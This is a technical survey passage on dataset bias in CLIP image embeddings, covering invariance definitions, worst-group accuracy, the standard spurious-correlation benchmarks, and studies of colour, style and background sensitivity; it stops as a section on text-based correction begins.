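# Domain invariance in CLIP features and the use of text to correct dataset bias

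## Dataset bias, invariance and how CLIP is used

OpenAI released CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in 2021. The model turns images and sentences into vectors, called embeddings, in a shared space where a photograph and its caption are close together. Engineers have since used its image embeddings to build classifiers, search tools and robots. A domain is a set of images that share conditions such as weather, background or style. An embedding, or a decision based on it, is domain-invariant if it stays the same when those conditions change but the subject of the picture does not. Training data rarely vary these conditions independently of the subject, so models come to depend on them. Because CLIP also handles text, researchers have tried to correct this dependence with written descriptions of the conditions.

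Suppose every bedroom in a training set has green walls and every kitchen has red ones. A model can learn to tell the rooms apart by recognising beds and stoves or by wall colour, and either rule fits the data perfectly. The link between room and colour is a dataset bias, a regularity in the training data that may not hold when the model is used. Wall colour is a spurious attribute because it goes with the label but does not define it. The rule "green means bedroom" is a shortcut because it uses the spurious attribute in place of the intended property. Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024), in *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, built houses with this kind of bias in a simulator, and their robot agent, which used a frozen CLIP image encoder, learned to search by wall colour.

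Ordinary testing does not expose a shortcut, because the training and test sets are usually random splits of one dataset, so the bedrooms in the test set are still green. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that work on test data drawn like the training data but fail on data that differ systematically from it. Its examples include a classifier that recognises cows on grass but not on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the X-ray, and did much worse on scans from new hospitals. The paper also argues that larger datasets do not remove the problem, because even very large ones contain systematic biases.

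### CLIP's objective and its uses

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each ending in a linear map into a shared embedding space. CLIP scales the resulting embeddings to length one and measures the similarity of two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which then equals their dot product.

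Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs. Write $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $v_i$ for the embedding of its caption. The loss is

$$
L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right].
$$

The left-hand fraction is the model's probability that image $i$ belongs with its own caption rather than any other in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the same probability for caption $i$ among the images. Lowering the loss therefore makes true pairs more similar and false pairs less similar, which is why researchers call the objective contrastive. The temperature $\tau$, which is learned along with the encoders, sets how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had 32,767 wrong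 captions. No term in the loss penalises information about colour or background, and where captions differ in such details, an encoder that records them gets a lower loss.

The same machinery yields a classifier without further training. For each class $c$ one writes a sentence $t_c$, such as "a photo of a bedroom", and assigns an image $x$ to the class whose sentence has the most similar embedding:

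$$
\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_c \; \cos\big(\phi_I(x),\, \phi_T(t_c)\big),
$$

where $\phi_I$ and $\phi_T$ are the image and text encoders. This is zero-shot classification. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 categories, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% in this way without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. Mathematically the procedure is a linear classifier in which the text encoder supplies the weights.

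A linear probe keeps the image encoder frozen and learns the classifier's weights from labelled examples. That usually raises accuracy on the dataset used for training, but it also lets the classifier exploit any biases in that dataset. When Radford and colleagues fitted a probe on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while average accuracy on seven collections of images from other sources fell slightly. They asked whether the gain came from spurious correlations but left the question open.

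Zero-shot use avoids the biases of the new dataset, except those the dataset shares with CLIP's web training data. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark with a factory's contact details. When they laid a similar watermark over the test images, zero-shot CLIP models became 12 to 16 points more accurate on the carton class. Photographs of cartons in LAION, a public web collection on which open versions of CLIP were trained, also carry watermarks. A ResNet-50, a common image network, trained on ImageNet alone gained 40 points, so CLIP relied on the watermark less.

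The name CLIP now covers a family of models. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tests 194 public ones and lists image retrieval, content moderation, recommendation and text-to-image generation among their uses. Some systems need CLIP only during training. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) uses CLIP to mark the regions of each training image that match a phrase such as "a photo of a bird", then trains a separate network to base its predictions on those regions. How well that network avoids bias depends on how well CLIP located the bird.

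### Three meanings of invariance

In this literature, "invariant" refers to conditions that differ considerably in strength. Let $X$ be an image, $Z=\phi_I(X)$ its embedding, $Y$ the label (the type of room) and $A$ the attribute (the colour of the walls).

Overall independence is the condition

$$
Z \perp A, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad P(Z \mid A=a) = P(Z \mid A=a') \;\text{ for all } a, a'.
$$

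Under this condition, embeddings of images with green walls have the same distribution as embeddings of images with red walls, so the colour cannot be predicted from the embedding any better than from the base rates. The condition is strict because, if room and colour are correlated in the data, even an embedding that recorded only the room would violate it.

Independence within each class makes the comparison only among images that share a label:

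$$
Z \perp A \mid Y, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad P(Z \mid A=a, Y=y) = P(Z \mid A=a', Y=y).
$$

Green bedrooms and red bedrooms now have the same distribution of embeddings, and so do green and red kitchens. Any classifier that receives only $Z$ is then equally accurate on green and red bedrooms.

An unchanged prediction concerns the classifier $f$ and single images. Let $X(a)$ be the image as it would look if the attribute had the value $a$ and everything else stayed as it was. The condition is

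$$
f(X(a)) = f(X(a')) \;\text{ for all } a, a'.
$$

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) formalizes this requirement by defining what a predictor must do to pass tests in which someone changes an irrelevant detail and checks whether the output changes.

A classifier's prediction can stay the same when the wall colour changes, even if the embedding satisfies neither kind of independence. Take an embedding with two coordinates, $Z=(r,c)$, where $r$ records the room and $c$ the wall colour. Both independence conditions fail because $c$ reveals the colour, both among all images and among bedrooms alone. But a classifier that uses only $r$ gives the same answer for every wall colour. A linear classifier with weights $w$ keeps its score after repainting if $w\cdot\big(Z(a)-Z(a')\big)=0$, which means that $w$ is perpendicular to the change that repainting causes in the embedding.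 Even if the score changes, the predicted class stays the same as long as the score does not cross the decision boundary. So recovering wall colour from CLIP embeddings does not prove that a classifier built on them uses wall colour.

The converse does not hold either, because independence within each class constrains only distributions. Repainting could still flip the answer for individual photographs if the flips cancelled out. No form of invariance guarantees accuracy. A classifier that answers "bedroom" to every image gives the same answer whatever the walls look like, but it is wrong about every other kind of room. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) uses "invariance" for a different requirement, that the probability of a label given the model's output, $P(Y\mid f(X))$, be the same in every training environment.

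Testing whether a prediction stays the same when an attribute changes requires pairs of images that differ only in that attribute. Photographs rarely come in such pairs, but compositing can produce them. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses images assembled from layers and swaps only the background, keeping the car, its pose and scale, and the object beside it the same. Most studies lack such pairs and instead compare accuracy between groups of different images.

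### Worst-group accuracy

A group is one combination of label and spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy is $\min_g \mathrm{acc}_g$, where $\mathrm{acc}_g$ is the share of correct answers in group $g$. The invented figures below show why worst-group accuracy is worth reporting. They describe a room classifier tested on 1,000 images in which 95% of bedrooms are green and 95% of kitchens are red.

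| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bedroom, green walls | 475 | 470 | 98.9% |
| Bedroom, red walls | 25 | 5 | 20.0% |
| Kitchen, red walls | 475 | 470 | 98.9% |
| Kitchen, green walls | 25 | 20 | 80.0% |
| All images | 1,000 | 965 | 96.5% |

The average accuracy is 96.5% and the worst-group accuracy is 20%. The same classifier would average 74.5% on a test set with equal numbers in each group, so a reported average needs an explanation of how the groups are weighted. Worst-group accuracy is also noisy when groups are small. In this table, one more correct answer among the red bedrooms would raise it by four points.

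### The benchmarks

Four image collections recur in this literature.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on its usual background, so only 56 of the 4,795 images show waterbirds on land. The test set splits each class equally between the two backgrounds.

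**CelebA hair colour.** The same study used 162,770 training photographs of celebrities for the task of telling blond from dark hair, with gender as the spurious attribute. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 images. Unlike the other three benchmarks, this one consists of unaltered photographs, so researchers can't create more examples for the smallest group.

Li and colleagues built **UrbanCars** by pasting cars onto urban or rural backgrounds and adding a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell urban body types (sedans, hatchbacks) from country ones (trucks, vans). The background and the added object each match the label 95% of the time, independently of each other. Combining label, background and object type gives eight groups. The appendix to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* lists 4,000 training images per class, so in only about ten per class do both the background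 and the object conflict with the label.

**Colored MNIST.** *Invariant Risk Minimization* used handwritten digits labelled as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. The digits were coloured red or green so that colour agreed with the resulting labels in 80% of cases in one training set, 90% in the other and 10% at test. A network trained in the usual way had an accuracy of 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test, while one given the digits in grey reached 73.0% at test.

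CLIP's results on the first two benchmarks show how misleading the average can be. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) compares zero-shot classification with linear probes, taking the linear-probe figures from earlier work by Zhang and Ré.

| Image encoder and task | Probe: average | Probe: worst group | Zero-shot: average | Zero-shot: worst group |
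|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 93.5% | 7.9% | 77.3% | 39.6% |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 94.7% | 11.9% | 82.3% | 75.9% |
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 97.6% | 65.9% | 84.4% | 45.3% |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 94.7% | 28.3% | 87.6% | 72.8% |

The probe has the better average in every row, but its worst-group result is worse in three of the four. This fits the suspicion that a classifier trained on labelled data learns the data's bias along with the task. The exception is the larger encoder, ViT-L/14, on Waterbirds, where the probe is better on both measures, so neither way of using CLIP is safer in general.

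Correction methods cannot be ranked by their published scores on these benchmarks, because the scores come from different versions of the datasets. Dunlap, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Using Language to Extend to Unseen Domains*, built a version of Waterbirds in which every training and validation image shows the bird on its usual background. Petryk and colleagues used both a 95% and a 100% version. In the 95% version, a method can give extra weight to the 56 images of waterbirds on land, but the 100% version has no such images, so the method has to get the missing information from somewhere else, such as a sentence. Validation data also affect the scores, because researchers use them to choose settings, and Sagawa and colleagues had a balanced validation set. Colored MNIST varies even more. In the version Dunlap and colleagues used, the task is to name all ten digits. Even digits are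 always red and odd ones always blue in training, and colours are random at test.

The studies also use different measures. Sagawa and colleagues report worst-group accuracy and an average weighted by each group's share of the biased training set, although their test set is balanced. Dunlap and colleagues report accuracy on the training domain, accuracy on the unseen domain and the mean of the two, but not worst-group accuracy. For UrbanCars, Li and colleagues prefer to measure how much accuracy drops when the background, the object or both are unusual, arguing that worst-group accuracy captures only the case where both are. Sarridis and colleagues report worst-group accuracy on the same images. Comparisons are sound within a study that ran its methods on one version of a dataset with one measure, but mostly unsound across studies.

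## What CLIP features record about colour, background and style

CLIP's image embeddings are not invariant to colour, background or style. Simple methods recover colour and style from them, and changing any of the three can change CLIP's zero-shot answers. Three similar-sounding findings have different practical consequences, depending on how someone uses the embeddings. An attribute may be decodable, meaning that a classifier trained to detect it can recover it from the embedding. It may also affect CLIP's zero-shot predictions, or those of a classifier trained on the embeddings for another task.

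An attribute can be decodable from CLIP features without affecting a prediction about something else, because changes perpendicular to a linear classifier's weights don't change its output. In zero-shot classification the weights are the text embeddings, while a trained classifier learns its own, so a change in wall colour may affect one classifier much more than the other.

### Colour

Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, tested how colour affects CLIP by showing it fruit and vegetables in unfamiliar colours. They started from a public collection of photographs of 37 kinds of fruit and vegetables and had ChatGPT sort the names by colour, which gave nine colours. They combined every colour with every name to get 333 phrases, such as "purple lemon". They downloaded 20 web images for each phrase and removed the irrelevant ones by hand, which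 left 6,050. Zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder classified 81.02% of the ordinary test images correctly but only 51.25% of the colour variants. It tended to confuse the variants with other things of the same colour, such as a yellow aubergine with a lemon.

Gare and colleagues attribute the whole 30-point fall to colour, but their design does not isolate it. The new images come from a different source and include sketches and drawings, so style changes along with colour. The new set also contains ordinary combinations such as green apples, which should make it easier. When the team added to each class name the attribute words that best matched its images, accuracy rose to 85.63% on the ordinary set and 55.09% on the colour variants, but the gap stayed as wide as before.

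When a picture contains two objects, CLIP can also assign the colour of one to the other. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) made 494 images, each showing photographs of two different fruits or vegetables side by side on a white background. To test the colour of a lemon, they used CLIP to compare the image with five versions of the sentence "In this picture, the color of the lemon is …", ending in red, yellow, purple, green or orange. CLIP was almost perfect when the picture contained a single object. With two objects, its accuracy fell below chance because in about 80% of cases it chose the colour of the other object, such as purple for a lemon beside an aubergine.

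Yamada and colleagues call this concept association bias. They propose that CLIP treats both the image and the sentence as unordered collections of concepts. The word "lemon" already covers the lemon and its usual yellow, so the sentence containing "purple", a colour associated with aubergines, best matches the rest of the image. If so, the bias should vanish when objects have colours that nobody associates with them. The team tested this with generated images, such as a red lemon beside a green aubergine. CLIP still named the colour of a single object correctly about 80% of the time, but with two objects it chose between the two colours almost at random, which suggests that it detected both colours without linking either to its object.

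The bias also occurs outside such staged pictures. Yamada and colleagues inspected 100 of CLIP's mistakes on colour questions from VQA-v2, a standard set of questions about photographs, and judged that about half fitted the pattern. Among the other models they tested, the bias was stronger in those trained to match images with text than in those trained to generate text. OFA, which learned only by predicting the next word, showed little or none. This suggests that the contrastive objective is a cause, although the evidence depends heavily on one model.

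CLIP features record white, grey and black less reliably than colours with a hue. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) generated 440,000 images, each with one plain shape on a uniform background, using 11 basic colours. They had CLIP complete the sentence "The color of the object is …". When shape and background both had a hue, CLIP named the shape's colour in 83% of images. When the shape was white, grey or black on a coloured background, it did so in only 0.15% and gave the background's colour in almost all the rest. When the sentence asked for the background's colour instead, and a coloured shape sat on a white, grey or black background, CLIP gave the shape's colour in 93% of images. CLIP therefore often named the hue in the image even when the sentence asked about the other part. A phrase such as "white walls" may likewise fail to match images of white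 walls, so it is worth testing before it is used to correct a bias.

Written words influence CLIP more than colour does. Arias and colleagues gave CLIP a version of the Stroop test, in which the name of one colour is printed in a different colour. On a white background, CLIP's answer matched the written word in 81.1% of images and the ink colour in 16.7%. On coloured backgrounds, it matched the ink colour in 2.4%.

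These failures may occur because the image embedding loses the link between a colour and its object, or the embedding may keep the link and it may be lost in the comparison with text. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested which explanation is right using computer-generated scenes with two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. For each kind of object, they fitted a linear probe to predict its colour or texture from the frozen image embedding, and tested the probe on combinations absent from its training data. They then had CLIP choose between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped ("blue cube and red sphere").

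| Set of scenes | Probe on image embeddings | Chance | Choice between captions | Chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLEVR | 96% | 12% | 56% | 50% |
| PUG:SPAR | 99% | 25% | 51% | 50% |
| PUG:SPARE | 95% | 12% | 50% | 50% |

The image embedding therefore records which attribute belongs to which object, but this information is lost when the embedding is compared with text. In a control that supports this reading, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to recognise which attributes are present without tying them to objects. A probe on those image embeddings reached only 66% accuracy, so having many dimensions is not enough for a probe to succeed. Probes on CLIP's text embeddings were at least 99% accurate, so the embeddings of correct and swapped captions can be told apart. But the difference between the two captions' embeddings does not align with the difference between the embeddings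 of the corresponding images. Matching improved when the team learned a linear map for the text embeddings, using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers.

The result has mixed implications for dataset bias. A classifier trained on the image embeddings can use fine detail, such as the colour of the walls as distinct from the colour of the sofa. Comparing a sentence with those embeddings may be less precise, and "red walls" may match red anywhere in the room.

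### Style

CLIP's image embeddings cluster by style. *UMFC* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) plotted the embeddings of images from DomainNet, a collection of about 569,000 images covering the same 345 categories in six domains: photographs, paintings, sketches, clip art, infographics and quick drawings. Images from the same domain clustered together, with clear gaps between domains. An ordinary clustering algorithm could largely sort the images by domain without domain labels. Because all six domains share the same categories, differences in subject do not readily explain the gaps. The embeddings clearly violate overall independence, the condition that embeddings have the same distribution for every value of the attribute, which here is style.

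Zero-shot accuracy varied just as widely, from 83.0% on photographs to 14.2% on quick drawings. Some of this difference arises because a few pen strokes carry less information about an object than a photograph does, whatever the embedding records about style. Liang and colleagues give no human score for comparison. The mistakes show more clearly that style affects CLIP's answers. CLIP assigned about 30% of the quick drawings to the categories "squiggle" or "line", and it favoured "paintcan" and "paintbrush" for paintings. Those class names happen to describe the style of the images. The move from photograph to drawing raises the score of "line" relative to that of "dog", even though the task concerns only content.

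Liang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's image encoder gives priority to domain over category. Their plot does not settle that, because distances in a two-dimensional picture of a space with hundreds of dimensions are a poor guide to how much room each kind of information takes up. Yu, Yoo and Lin, in *CLIPCEIL*, made a more direct measurement. They treated each of the embedding's 512 coordinates, or channels, separately, using OfficeHome, a collection of 65 kinds of household and office objects shown as art, clip art, product pictures and photographs. Let $\bar z^{(m)}_k$ be the average value of channel $m$ over all images in domain $k$, and $\bar z^{(m)}$ the mean of those averages over the $K$ domains. The channel's sensitivity to domain is

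$$
V_d^{(m)}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\bar z^{(m)}_k-\bar z^{(m)}\big)^2 ,
$$

and its sensitivity to class, $V_c^{(m)}$, is the same quantity computed over classes. Many channels varied noticeably between domains, and many others hardly varied between classes.

Yu and colleagues then kept the 400 channels with the lowest $V_d-V_c$, dropped the other 112 from both the image and text embeddings, and classified as usual. Average accuracy rose from 82.4% to 83.5%. The gain was 2.2 points on art but only 0.3 on clip art, the hardest domain. Since the selection used class labels as well as domain labels, part of the gain may come from dropping channels that were useless for these 65 classes. The gain may be small because a change of style need not line up with single coordinates. If its effect is spread over hundreds of them, deleting 112 leaves much of it in place.

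### Background

Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, shows the effect of background with the subject held fixed. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that zero-shot CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% of the same birds on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. This classifier was not trained on Waterbirds, so its dependence on background must come from CLIP's own training.

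Researchers disagree about whether CLIP depends on backgrounds more than other models do. Its good results on altered versions of ImageNet had suggested that it depends on them less. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) objected that those tests were designed around the weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet, and they built a test called CounterAnimal around CLIP's weaknesses.

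They collected 300 to 800 photographs per animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations, and labelled each background by hand. They then measured zero-shot accuracy for each animal on each type of background, using a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on 400 million LAION pairs. Where accuracy differed by more than five points, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a "hard" group. The resulting dataset covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. For example, the model correctly classified 97.6% of polar bears on snow (easy) but 70.9% on grass (hard).

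| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used for selection) | LAION, 400 million | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion (filtered) | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
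| Supervised ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Every CLIP model that Wang and colleagues tested did worse on the hard group, including models with other architectures and other training data, so the selection did not merely pick up the quirks of one network. Their conclusion that ImageNet models are more robust to these backgrounds is less certain, because they chose the backgrounds on which a CLIP model failed, which biases the test against CLIP. Other tests can favour CLIP for the same reason. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) reports that ImageNet-A, another common test, includes only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

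In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models on ImageNet photographs labelled for factors such as pose, colour and background. For each factor, they tested whether a model did better on the affected photographs than its overall accuracy would predict. By this measure, CLIP models did better than the ImageNet models on six of the ten factors, including colour and texture, but worse on pose and partial views. On background, they followed the same trend as the ImageNet models. CLIP probably depends on backgrounds about as much as ordinary classifiers do, though on different backgrounds.

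The more serious objection to CounterAnimal is that its two groups may differ in more than background. A flamingo photographed against the sky is probably flying, and one photographed against water is probably standing. Two replies examine this objection. One, *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), uses a method called OCCAM to mask out the animal's surroundings before classification. The gaps between easy and hard photographs for two of the strongest CLIP models, about 10 and 6 points, hardly changed, although masking should have shrunk them if background had been the cause.

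*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) examined which parts of an image led to CLIP's errors. The method groups the patches of an image into clusters with similar content, hides each cluster from the encoder in turn, and records how far the similarity to the predicted class falls. If the regions that matter most lie outside the animal, the error counts as background-driven. A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.2% of the mistakes in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of all photographs in each group. They therefore account for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate. About 60% of the mistakes were confusions between similar species, such as a jaguar taken for a cheetah.

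This method probably undercounts the influence of background. It measures which regions raise the similarity to the predicted class, but a prediction depends on the difference in similarity between two classes. A jaguar on open grassland may match "cheetah" mainly because of its spots, while the grass adds just enough similarity to put "cheetah" ahead of "jaguar". Even so, the method's results and the masking result together make the raw accuracy drops on CounterAnimal an unreliable measure of how much CLIP relies on background.

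To vary background on its own, Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place photographs from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings each, from beaches to kitchens. The accuracy of the same CLIP model fell by 23.8 points on average, and the share of background-driven errors rose to 15.6%. Flaws from the editing may account for some of the fall. The effect was very uneven across classes. Three lost little or nothing and three others lost more than 50 points, so an average over many classes can hide a severe problem in the few that someone needs. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), which sorts the images of each class by how strongly they show spurious cues, found that the vulnerable classes tend to be the same from one model to the next, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models.

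When Agarwal and colleagues shrank the object in the edited images, the share of background-driven errors roughly doubled for most of the 18 models they tested. In the largest model, ViT-bigG, the share rose from 17.8% to 32.7%.

### Larger models and more data

Larger CLIP models trained on more data are more accurate on ordinary benchmarks, and results on CounterAnimal give some evidence that larger models also depend less on spurious attributes. Among models trained on the two-billion-pair LAION collection, Wang and colleagues found that the drop shrank from 24.2 points for the small ViT-B/32 to 10.6 for ViT-bigG. Adding more data of the same kind had little effect, since moving from 400 million to two billion LAION pairs reduced the drop by only one or two points for the two larger encoders on which they made the comparison.

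In July 2026 Sarridis and colleagues published a much broader test, covering 194 public models from 16 families. The models have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and were trained on 24 datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion samples. The test measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and zero-shot worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. Hair colour correlates with gender in CelebA, and the type of car correlates with both the background and a second object in UrbanCars. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two orderings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

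| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

The number of parameters predicts a model's ImageNet accuracy fairly well but barely predicts its worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy is also a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, with a correlation of 0.27. For example, three models with similar ImageNet scores differ in their worst-group accuracy.

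| Model | ImageNet | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-SO400M-14-SigLIP-384 | 83.1% | 89.2% | 86.4% |
| ViT-gopt-16-SigLIP2-384 | 85.0% | 85.8% | 73.6% |
| ViT-bigG-14-worldwide-378 | 83.0% | 86.0% | 31.2% |

The first and last of these differ by 0.1 points on ImageNet and by 55 on UrbanCars. The task has only two classes, so 31.2% is well below the 50% that guessing would achieve on that group. The CelebA results don't predict this failure either, so a model that passes a test for one bias can still fail badly on another.

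Correlations across such a mixed collection cannot separate the effect of size from that of everything else that changed as models grew. Sarridis and colleagues therefore found 11 sets of models. Within each set, the models share a family, training data, image resolution and patch size (the size of the squares into which the encoder cuts an image) and differ only in network size. These sets contain 26 pairs of models. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 pairs, by 2.6 points on average over all 26. On CelebA it was worse in 16, with an average loss of 0.6 points. On UrbanCars it was better in 12 and worse in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 points.

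The effect of model size on UrbanCars scores is better described as unpredictable than as negative. In the published scores, that average loss comes mainly from two related families, SigLIP and SigLIP2, whose nine comparisons average a fall of 15 points. The other 17 comparisons average a rise of about 1.5 points. Scores also rise and fall as models grow. In one set trained on LAION, four models of increasing size scored 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%.

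The contrast with CounterAnimal is smaller than it looks. When Sarridis and colleagues split UrbanCars by the kind of conflict, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.49 for cars where only the background was unusual, 0.25 where only the second object was, and 0.16 where both were. Larger models do seem to be more accurate when the background is unusual, as Wang and colleagues found, but their advantage is less consistent when two misleading cues point the same way. Since much of the gap on CounterAnimal comes from confusion between similar species, some of the improvement there may also reflect better recognition of animals in general.

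The wording of the class descriptions affects these results. Using the 80 standard ImageNet sentence templates raised the correlation between model size and the UrbanCars result from 0.05 to 0.19, and the correlation for training-set size from 0.41 to 0.49. Training-set size still had the stronger correlation, but the near-zero figure for model size depended on the choice of prompts.

Both studies also attribute better results to careful selection of training data. On CounterAnimal, ViT-L/14 models trained on filtered collections dropped by 9 to 10 points, compared with 16 points for the same architecture trained on two billion LAION pairs. Sarridis and colleagues report an average of 78.7% on UrbanCars for models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated collection, and 54.1% for those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they class as unfiltered. They attribute the 25-point gap to curation alone.

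Their own figures do not support so strong a claim. DFNDR-2B adds a step called dataset reinforcement to the filtering, and the models trained on the two collections also differ in design. In other comparisons, filtering does not consistently help. The filtered DataComp-1B and the unfiltered CommonPool-1B both average 62.0% on UrbanCars, although the filtered collection leads by 81.1% to 52.7% on CelebA. MetaCLIP2-2.5B, another curated collection, averages 49.7% on UrbanCars, less than the supposedly unfiltered CommonCrawl. Filters usually select for how well a caption fits its image. A well-fitting caption such as "a pickup truck on a farm" leaves the link between trucks and farms intact, so it is unsurprising that filtering helps with some biases and not others.

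Smaller image patches, which give the model finer detail, may help when the misleading cue is part of the scene. In seven matched comparisons, raising the patch size from 16 to 32 pixels lowered the UrbanCars result by 6.8 points on average, with drops in six of the seven. Agarwal and colleagues compared two DataComp models and found that the one with larger patches had a larger share of background-driven errors (23.6% against 14.2%). On CelebA, where a face fills the picture, patch size made little difference.

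Choosing a newer model does not guarantee robustness to bias. SigLIP2 was more robust than CLIP on nearly all the unusual or text-bearing images tested by Jia and colleagues, but Sarridis and colleagues found that one SigLIP2 model scores 83.2% on the worst group of UrbanCars and another only 34.4%. This second study covers only two biases and only zero-shot use of public models with at most 3.6 billion parameters, but it gives anyone choosing such a model good reason to test it for the particular bias that concerns them.

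### Classifiers trained on the embeddings

A classifier trained on CLIP embeddings can add the biases of its own training data to those of CLIP. Gare and colleagues' results show this effect for a single ResNet-50 encoder, which they tested with a zero-shot classifier that uses the bare class names and with a linear probe trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Change |
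|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet | 55.3% | 73.1% | +17.8 |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 49.4% | 61.6% | +12.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (line drawings) | 31.6% | 33.0% | +1.5 |
| ImageNet-A (misleading photographs) | 20.9% | 18.7% | −2.2 |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and the like) | 58.1% | 52.2% | −6.0 |

Training improved results greatly on photographs and barely at all on sketches, and it made them worse on art and cartoons. Both columns use the same embeddings, so the difference must come from the probe's weights. The weights rely on properties that identify objects in photographs but not in other kinds of pictures.

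*Spuriosity Rankings* found the same with a measure closer to dataset bias. The measure compares a model's accuracy on the images of a class with the weakest spurious cues to the accuracy expected from its results on the images with the strongest. Fitting a linear classifier with ImageNet labels on top of a frozen CLIP encoder lowered this measure markedly. *From What to How* (2025) also found zero-shot CLIP more robust to spurious cues than linear classifiers, although CLIP did much worse with ambiguous class names, such as "crane" for both the bird and the machine, and with text inside images. The worst-group results that Chuang and colleagues list for Waterbirds and CelebA fit this pattern with one exception, so a model trained on biased data is likely, but not certain, to rely on a shortcut.

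Wang and colleagues found that training CLIP with its own objective did not make it noticeably more robust than ordinary training with labels, even when the captions named the background separately from the object. Their images showed nine kinds of object pasted onto coloured backgrounds, with each kind tied to one colour in 80% of the training images. They fine-tuned the whole of CLIP, including its encoders, with captions of the form "a photo of" the object, or with longer captions that also gave the colour of the background. When they broke the link between object and colour at test time, the model's accuracy still depended on that link, even after training with the longer captions.

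## Why a difference between two sentences can move an image feature

Methods that correct dataset bias with text assume that a change in wording and the matching change in a picture move CLIP's embeddings in roughly the same direction. Take a photograph of a bedroom with blue walls, and the same photograph with the walls repainted red. The assumption is

$$
\phi_I(X(\text{red}))-\phi_I(X(\text{blue})) \;\approx\; \alpha\,\big[\phi_T(\text{"red wall"})-\phi_T(\text{"blue wall"})\big],\qquad \alpha>0 .
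$$

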